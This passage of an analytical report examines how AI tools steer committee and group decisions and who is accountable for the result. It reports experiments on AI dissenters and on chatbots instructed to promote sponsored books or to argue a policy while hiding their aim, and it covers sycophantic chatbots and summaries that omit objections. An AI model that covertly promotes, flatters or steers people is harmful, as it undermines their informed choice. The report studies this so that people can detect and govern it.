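A group under pressure to agree may benefit from having someone argue the other side. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) reports that people in this role often argue weakly for views they do not hold. The paper also describes an earlier experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which an AI devil's advocate could improve a group's risk predictions under the right conditions. The facilitators in the hiring task also sent some devil's advocate messages, but mixed them with summaries and nudges.

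Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, tested AI dissent in groups where disagreeing carried a risk. They formed 12 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". Instructions led the seniors to favour a safe option and the junior to favour a bolder one. Juniors believed that the seniors would decide whether they received a bonus. Each group made one decision without AI and another with an AI that questioned the majority's view about every eight messages.

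With the AI, juniors' satisfaction with the outcome rose from 4.08 to 4.96 on a seven-point scale, and seniors' rose from 5.72 to 6.19. Juniors' psychological safety rose from 3.67 to 4.08, but this increase could easily be due to chance.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) reported on 24 such groups in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*. Half had the same kind of AI. In the other half, the junior could also send the AI a private message, which it reworded and posted as its own opinion. The seniors did not know the junior could do this.

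| Juniors' averages | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety (1–7) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised (1–7) | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process (1–7) | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

The private channel was meant to make disagreement safer, but it made juniors feel less safe. Juniors lost nothing when seniors ignored one of the AI's own objections, but when seniors ignored a relayed message, the junior who had sent it knew the opinion was their own. Juniors with the channel typed more but sent about the same number of messages, and the increase in typing was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

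The two papers probably share 12 groups, because juniors' safety scores with the AI's counterarguments have the same mean and standard deviation in both, and two juniors' remarks appear in both in nearly the same words. If they do, the favourable evidence comes from 12 groups rather than 24. The overlap would also explain why safety seems to rise with counterarguments in the earlier paper but fall slightly in the table. The table's "No AI" column averages all 24 juniors, but those who later had only counterarguments would have started at 3.67, and those who later had the private channel at about 4.83.

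An AI dissenter leans against whatever the majority favours. If it points out a risk that nobody had considered, it informs the group. But because it would have objected to the opposite choice just as readily, its objection alone is not evidence of which option is better. A group that changes its mind only because the AI keeps objecting has been steered. With three or more options, the AI can also steer the group by choosing which alternative to defend.

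Most decisions still matched what the seniors wanted, so there is little sign that this happened here. But there were too few groups to detect a modest effect, and the seniors always initially favoured the safe option. An experimenter could learn more by randomly assigning which option the majority starts with and whether the AI challenges or supports it.

Perhaps more importantly, juniors were happier with decisions that hardly changed. This is a benefit if they felt able to speak, but less so if an organisation uses the AI's objections as proof that it considered the alternatives. Some participants also found the AI less useful over time, and one senior described increasingly ignoring it.

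### Labels and warnings

The most obvious remedy for a biased tool is to tell people about the bias. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested this in two experiments with 2,012 e-book readers, each choosing a book alone. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. When a search page listed the sponsored books at the top, people chose one 22.4% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. When a chatbot was instructed to promote those books, people chose one 61.2% of the time.

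Another group received a warning that the chatbot would promote certain products and saw a "Sponsored" label on each one. They still chose a sponsored book 55.5% of the time. If people the chatbot did not steer had a one-in-five chance of picking a sponsored book, it steered just over half of people without the label and 44% of people with it.

That difference was not statistically significant. The standard errors are compatible with the label having no effect or reducing sponsored choices by about 12 percentage points. The researchers also tested the labelled and unlabelled chatbots in separate experiments about two weeks apart, which weakens the comparison.

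The label helped people notice the promotion, but not by much. The researchers scored how accurately people identified the promoted books, giving a zero to anyone who noticed no bias. The average score was 17.9% without the label and 35.1% with it.

One reason may be that the label marked only the sponsored books, while the chatbot promoted them partly by describing the others briefly or with reservations. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot did more of this, although this is only a correlation. A reader who sees the label can discount the praise for a sponsored book but still doesn't know what was good about the alternatives.

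Afterwards, people could keep their book or take a dollar instead, and about a third kept the book. They chose again after learning which books had been sponsored and what the experiment was about. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to the debriefing test, though it offered people money rather than another book. Among people who had used the promoting chatbot, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points, whether or not they had seen labels. They seem to have learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

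Other experiments on individuals suggest that the content of a disclosure matters. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to ensure that users know they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested such a label on 1,500 people in the UK who talked to a chatbot arguing for a policy. Attitudes moved 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without the label and 13.1 points with it. Almost everyone already knew they were talking to an AI.

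A third group also saw the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. Their attitudes moved only 6.3 points. The fuller disclosure also made people think less of the methods used by the campaign behind the chatbot and support tougher penalties for the campaign.

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned people that AI models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 people, such warnings cut attitude change by about half. Also telling people which side the AI would argue made no detectable difference, so warnings may not need to include it.

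Warnings have failed elsewhere. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a personal conflict with a chatbot that took their side. A label saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong reduced their trust in it, but did not detectably reduce their confidence that they were right. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote with biased autocomplete suggestions. Naaman, one of the researchers, told *Scientific American* that the team had warned people before and after writing and that "nothing helped".

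These results may differ because a warning gives people a reason to discount the AI but nothing to believe instead. People in the political experiments could return to an opinion they had already stated. Someone choosing an unfamiliar book has no earlier opinion, and someone whose chatbot agrees with them would return to the same opinion the chatbot supported. The autocomplete result fits this explanation less well, since people presumably had some views on the issues. If the explanation is broadly right, a warning will help least when a committee is choosing between two options it knows only from the AI's account.

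Warnings can also make people discount good advice. Vicente and Matute (2026) found in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* that people in a medical task were less likely to follow an AI's wrong suggestions when its record was described in terms of errors instead of accuracy. That caution would help a hospital committee if its tool were wrong, but not if it led members to dismiss a true statement about patients going blind.

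A useful disclosure to a committee would include the tool's instructions, who wrote them and which options the tool left out. But if a leaning comes from training, there is no instruction to disclose. The supplier could instead run the tool many times on the same papers, with the options in different orders, and report how often it recommended each one. "This tool chose the eye clinic in 18 of 20 runs" would be more informative than "AI-generated". This is only a proposal, and members might mistake the 18 runs for 18 independent votes.

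Salvi and colleagues suggest going beyond disclosure, for example by separating recommendations from commercial aims and having independent auditors inspect a tool's instructions. They did not test either measure.

### Presenting both sides

A tool could give evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes this approach, known as evaluative AI. For example, a system for diagnosing skin conditions would rule out the unlikely ones, list several plausible ones, and give the evidence for and against each, leaving the doctor to decide.

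Listing the advantages of both clinics should reduce the hospital tool's steering by selective facts, because the committee sees both sets of advantages whichever clinic the tool favors. The tool could still steer the committee by putting one clinic first, by describing it more vividly, or by deciding which options are plausible enough to list. The committee may also mistake a longer case for a better one.

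No experiment covered here has randomly assigned groups to one-sided or two-sided advice and measured the steering effect. The indirect evidence from individuals is mixed. In the stock experiment, all participants had arguments for and against each company, yet the AI's arguments still changed their rankings. Tsuchiya and Baba found that disagreement among AI advisers made people less likely to follow the majority, but did not necessarily make their decisions more accurate.

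Evaluative AI also takes more effort to use, and people may prefer a simple recommendation. A committee given four pages of balanced evidence at the end of a long meeting might well ask the tool to recommend an option. Members could reduce that temptation by reading the evidence beforehand, or by asking for the best case for each option in separate conversations, so that neither case is written as a reply to the other.

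### Reserving decisions for people

Some organisations may want to reserve certain decisions for people. They usually reserve the final decision, but that can be too late if the AI has already influenced the methods behind it, as in the farm experiment.

It would make more sense to reserve for people the choices that depend on the organisation's values and determine what the evidence will look like. Before consulting the tool, the hospital committee could decide how to measure waiting times, which projects to consider and in what order to vote. The tool could then do the calculations and check them. The brainstorming teams wanted a similar split, with the AI sorting notes and people coming up with the ideas, but their preference does not show that this leads to better decisions.

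No study seems to have directly tested reserved decisions on either individuals or groups. Reserving decisions could have considerable drawbacks: a committee might choose a poor measure that the tool would have warned it about, and its chair may have a stronger leaning than the software. One compromise is to let members choose first and then ask the tool only for errors or missing facts. An experiment could compare committees that reserve the choice of measure for members with committees that reserve only the final vote, using tools whose leanings are set by coin flip. If the reasoning is right, the steering effect should be smaller when members choose the measure.

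## Who is accountable for a steered decision

Suppose the hospital committee funds the eye clinic, and a patients' group asks why the diabetes clinic got nothing. The members readily answer that waits at the eye clinic were growing, the project was ready to start, and its results would be easy to measure. All five regard the plan as their own. But their AI tool wrote the briefing and summarised the discussion, and nobody can remember whether a member or the tool first suggested that easily measured results were important.

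Someone is accountable for a decision if they can give the reasons for it, could have decided otherwise, and answer for the result. Steering weakens each of these conditions, even when the committee seems to meet all three.

The members can give reasons for choosing the eye clinic, but those reasons don't explain the choice if a tool with the opposite leaning would have led them to give equally good reasons for the diabetes clinic. Similarly, the analysts who repeated an agent's arguments without mentioning the agent gave their readers reasons that may not explain their conclusions. The members could have voted the other way, but they could hardly have voted for a project that neither they nor the tool had thought of. The committee can say that it followed a respectable process, and the supplier can say that its tool only gave advice, so the patients' group may find that nobody thinks anything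 needs to change.

### Many hands

Even before AI tools existed, it was often hard to say who was responsible for an organisation's decisions. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, calls this the problem of many hands, a name he gave it in 1980. When many people contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard even in principle to identify who is responsible for the result. An AI tool adds more people. One company trains the model, another writes its instructions, somebody at the hospital connects it to the committee's papers, and a secretary types the question.

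Thompson thinks the ordinary tests of individual responsibility still work better than people assume. A person is responsible for an outcome if their act or omission helped cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Under the standard causal test, something is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it.

Steering experiments come close to measuring this, but only across many groups. With a follow rate of f whichever way the tool leans, the steering effect is 2f − 1. If no committee defies the tool out of contrariness, the probability that one that followed it would have chosen differently under the opposite leaning is

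(2f − 1) / f

At the analysts' follow rate of 86%, this is 84%. It passes one half only when the follow rate exceeds two-thirds.

A court that judges each decision separately could miss a tool's influence. Suppose 100 committees use a tool, 65 follow its leaning, and the leaning changed 30 of those 65 decisions. The probability that it changed any given one of the 65 is then 46%. A judge who asked, for each of these committees, whether the leaning more likely than not made the difference would answer no every time.

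Thompson's other test concerns ignorance and compulsion. Ignorance is an excuse unless it is deliberate or negligent. An executive who did not foresee a particular mistake can still be negligent if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. A committee using an AI tool for the first time might reasonably not know that the tool favours one sort of project, but a hospital that has used it for two years without checking for this has a weaker excuse.

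Having few options does not fully excuse a decision, but Thompson says that praise or blame should specify which alternatives were realistically available. If an AI tool listed four projects for a committee, the committee is responsible for its choice among the projects it considered, and whoever set up the tool has to explain why it listed those four.

He also rejects the excuse that any other committee would have followed the tool. If one hospital could escape responsibility that way, two hundred hospitals could too.

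He would make named people responsible for the design of the process before anything goes wrong. They should be independent and know the organisation well, though he admits these requirements can conflict. For example, the person at the hospital who best understands the AI tool may also have persuaded everyone to buy it.

### Whether the group is responsible as a group

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organised group can be an agent in its own right, because its judgements can differ from those of its members. Suppose the hospital committee will fund a new project only if it is urgent, would work and is affordable. Two members think it isn't urgent, two others think it wouldn't work, and the fifth thinks the hospital can't afford it. Each member accepts that the other two conditions are met, so a majority accepts each condition, but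 all five oppose the project.

If the committee votes on the project as a whole, the project loses five to nothing. If it votes on the three questions separately, it finds that the project is urgent and that it would work, each by three to two, and that it is affordable, by four to one. The committee is then bound to a project that none of its members wants. An AI tool that drafts the agenda as three questions instead of one has reversed the decision, yet every member can truthfully say that they were against the project.

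Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, report that Pettit finds a "problem of no hands" in some joint actions, where the group is responsible but none of its members is. They think Pettit draws this conclusion too quickly. In the hospital example, the members could at least have objected to the procedure when they saw where it was leading, so they share some responsibility for letting it stand.

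List and Pettit argue that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options on the evidence, and controls which one it takes. A committee steered by AI suggestions will usually still meet these conditions. But if the same tool supplies the committee's evidence, list of options and minutes, the committee is less able to judge the options than it probably believes.

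### Blaming the nearest person

Blame may fall on one person even when many share responsibility. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines how this can happen to someone who had little control over an automated system. That person protects the system by taking the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from a different tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. The plant's managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the filters that started the accident. Newspapers nevertheless blamed human error. Elish argues that the focus on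 the operators' mistakes hid the part played by designers, managers and regulators.

At the hospital, people might blame the secretary who typed the question or the chair who signed the minutes. The comparison with a control room is inexact, because a committee usually has more time and can get its information elsewhere. It fits best when the tool hides that something is missing. A summary that omits the only objection to a plan is rather like the tank that stayed full, since it gives the people in charge a false reason to feel safe.

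### Should the committee own the decision?

On one view, a group that adopts advice is responsible for the resulting decision. The hospital committee could have rejected the recommendation, and patients need one body they can complain to. If committees could blame their tools, those that checked the advice least would have the best excuse. Boards have long taken advice from consultants with leanings, and nobody thinks that hiring a consultant makes a board less responsible.

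The opposing view is that those who build, configure and deploy the tool should share responsibility. *The Responsibility of Advisers* (Thompson, 2004) discusses human advisers to officials. People usually blame the official who made the decision and excuse the adviser, except in cases such as deception. Thompson disputes the usual grounds for excusing advisers, which concern causation, the adviser's intentions and the adviser's role. He thinks each may bear on responsibility but none settles it alone.

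Nobody can usefully punish an AI tool, but its supplier could detect steering that a committee can't. The charity experiments tentatively suggest that a neutral-seeming facilitator moved money away from one charity. If it did, no single group could have noticed, because the shift appears only in a comparison of many groups. A supplier with thousands of customers could make that comparison.

There seems to be good reason for the committee and the tool's supplier to share responsibility, but sharing it doesn't have to reduce the committee's part. The committee can owe the patients a full explanation while the supplier owes the committee an account of the tool's biases. How much blame each deserves depends largely on who could have found the problem with reasonable effort. The committee should have caught a bias that it could have exposed by asking the same question with the clinics in the opposite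 order, but if finding the bias would have taken thousands of runs, that was the supplier's job.

### What human approval is worth in law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have a legal effect on them or affect them to a similar degree. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent. European data protection authorities still treat a decision as solely automated if a person gives only token approval to the computer's recommendation. They expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

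In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. When she asked SCHUFA about the score, it described its method only in general terms and argued that the lender had made the decision. If the Court had accepted that argument, SCHUFA could have refused to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not have explained it because it did not know how the score worked.

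The Court did not specify what counts as "strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal, but less extreme cases will be harder to judge from an organisation's files. In the MIT Solve experiment, for example, more than half of the rejections that matched the AI's advice would probably have happened without it, but an inspector could not have known this from the decisions alone.

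Both Article 22 and the ruling protect individuals. They could help a job applicant whom a hiring panel rejected on an AI's advice, but not a clinic that lost its funding. The ruling also concerned a numerical score. The same reasoning could apply to a written summary of the candidates if a panel relied on it just as heavily, but the Court did not decide that.

Company law gives more protection to people who rely on advice. In Delaware, where many large US companies are registered, the law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees. It also protects directors who rely on outside experts, if the company chose the expert with care and the directors reasonably believe the matter is within the expert's competence. The statute refers to persons, so it is doubtful that an AI tool counts as an expert. A report that an officer wrote with an AI tool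 would probably count as the officer's, which makes the tool's role easy to overlook.

Directors who rely on others' work must still use their own judgment. In 2011 an Australian court found that directors of the property group Centro had breached their duties by approving accounts that listed around A$2 billion of short-term debt as long-term. They had relied on managers and auditors, but the court expected them to read the accounts and notice an error that their own knowledge should have revealed. That reasoning would be harder to apply to a board whose AI tool had led it to one of two sound options, because careful reading would not have revealed anything wrong.

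### The AI Act in December 2026

The human oversight rule looks like the part of the EU's AI Act most relevant to steering. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to enable overseers to understand the systems' limits, interpret their output, and override or stop them. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when a system makes recommendations.

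Nobody has to comply with the EU's high-risk rules yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons. The dates below come mainly from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on certain manipulative techniques | February 2025 |
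| Support for staff's AI literacy | February 2025, relaxed in 2026 |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | August 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | August 2026 |
| Human oversight of high-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The provisions that took effect on 2 December 2026 concern sexual deepfakes and the marking of AI-generated content, so they do little for a committee steered by AI suggestions. The literacy duty is more relevant, but organisations now only have to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, whereas they previously had to ensure it. Telling people they were dealing with an AI did little to reduce its influence in the experiments on labels.

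Even when the oversight rule applies, awareness of automation bias may not achieve much. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on the providers of AI systems and does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. In a committee, the context includes where the chair puts the AI's recommendation on the agenda and how much time the chair allows to discuss it. The rule also concerns the individuals an organisation assigns to oversight. If it assigns every member of a committee, each may assume that another is doing it.

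The ban on manipulation already applies, and it explicitly covers AI systems that distort the behaviour of groups as well as individuals. But the system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These techniques must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be likely to cause significant harm. A tool that honestly argues for one of two good clinics would meet few of these conditions, however often committees followed it.

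### Tools that only suggest or summarise

Many of the tools in the experiments would probably fall outside the high-risk rules. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the Act's list of high-risk uses in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement is exhaustive. The list includes choosing job candidates but does not appear to include choosing which clinic to improve, although that choice may affect far more people.

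The European Commission's *Article 6* exempts a system with a listed use from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. Systems that perform only a preparatory task can qualify, unless they profile individuals. The provider assesses whether a system qualifies and documents the assessment before selling the system.

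Suggesting topics or summarising discussions can steer a group, even though both sound preparatory. The draft guidelines partly recognise this. Under them, a preparatory function loses the exemption if it structures or feeds into output that materially influences an individual case. A provider can't avoid the rules by splitting one system into several parts that each look harmless, and adding a human reviewer doesn't by itself make a system low-risk.

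On this reading, a tool that summarises applications for a hiring panel could well count as high-risk, but it is hard to know whether the tool materially influences the panel. Providers could measure this by randomising what the tool emphasises, though neither Article 6 nor this part of the draft guidelines calls for such a test. A provider could therefore sincerely call its summaries preparatory without having tested their effect on any panel.

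General-purpose meeting assistants are a further problem because the Act classifies a tool by the purpose its provider intended. An assistant sold for ordinary meetings is not high-risk at the time of sale, even if a hiring panel later uses it to compare candidates. The Act can transfer the provider's duties to an organisation that changes a tool's purpose in this way, but a panel that merely left its usual assistant running may not realise it has changed the tool's purpose.

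### Tracing ideas from proposer to decider

An organisation can keep better records than the law requires. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) shows what a detailed record might look like. In three sessions totalling more than 50 active hours, one scientist, rather than a human committee, worked with a team of AI agents to map films of tiny crystals at an X-ray facility at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. A lead agent passed work to four specialist agents, which ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and drew charts.

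The system saved every message between the scientist and the agents. Afterwards, an AI auditor searched the messages for ideas, decisions, findings and corrections, and linked each decision to the ideas and evidence behind it. A link counted only if at least two of three AI checks confirmed it.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas with a recorded decision | 394 | 585 | 455 |
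| Proposed by the scientist | 23% | 21% | 24% |
| First decided by the scientist | 47% | 41% | 40% |
| Scientist's decisions that drew on the agents' ideas or evidence | 62% | 52% | 56% |

The scientist is recorded as a decider almost twice as often as a proposer. In the third session, the scientist was the first to decide on 182 ideas, 100 of which the agents had proposed. Ordinary minutes would have recorded 182 human decisions without showing that most of the ideas came from software.

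The agents were not necessarily in charge. The scientist set the goals, and one instruction to look for the boundary between two regions may matter more than fifty suggestions about file names. About 80% of the scientist's ideas were eventually adopted, compared with 65% of the lead agent's. The scientist also caught mistakes the agents had missed. In one case, the lead agent had confirmed that the smallest step between measurements was set to 0.01 mm, but the scientist saw on a chart that the measurements were still 0.05 mm apart. Another agent then corrected the program.

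This example also shows why naming the proposer is not enough. The audit credits the scientist with noticing the problem, but an agent had drawn the chart. If the agent had plotted something else, the scientist might have noticed a different problem or none. Similarly, a committee member may sincerely propose a project after reading a summary that made it look urgent. The record would name the member as the proposer but leave out the summary's influence.

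Nor can the audit distinguish steering from informing, because nobody assigned the agents' leanings at random.

The links in these decision chains are approximate. A human checker confirmed only 8 of 13 randomly chosen chains, while two AI models from another company confirmed 84–87% of a larger sample. When Luthra and colleagues counted only chains that both models accepted, the share of all decisions that drew on another participant's input fell from 42–52% to 37–46%. The broad pattern held, but such a record isn't reliable enough to settle who deserves blame for a particular decision without reading the messages.

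The reasons for a hospital committee's decision would be hard to reconstruct, because its members talk in corridors and consult AI tools at home, and harder still if no one tries until someone complains. Luthra and colleagues cite earlier work on microscopy in which researchers could not fully recover the reasons for decisions from the instruments' records. But if software records every word, a junior member may be less willing to question the chair.

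A shorter record would capture much of what matters. It could include the tool's instructions and the papers it received, every option it listed, each member's view before seeing its advice, and who or what first raised each reason given for the final decision. This record would not show projects that nobody suggested, but somebody could use the hospital's saved instructions and papers to rerun the tool several times and see which other projects it might have listed.
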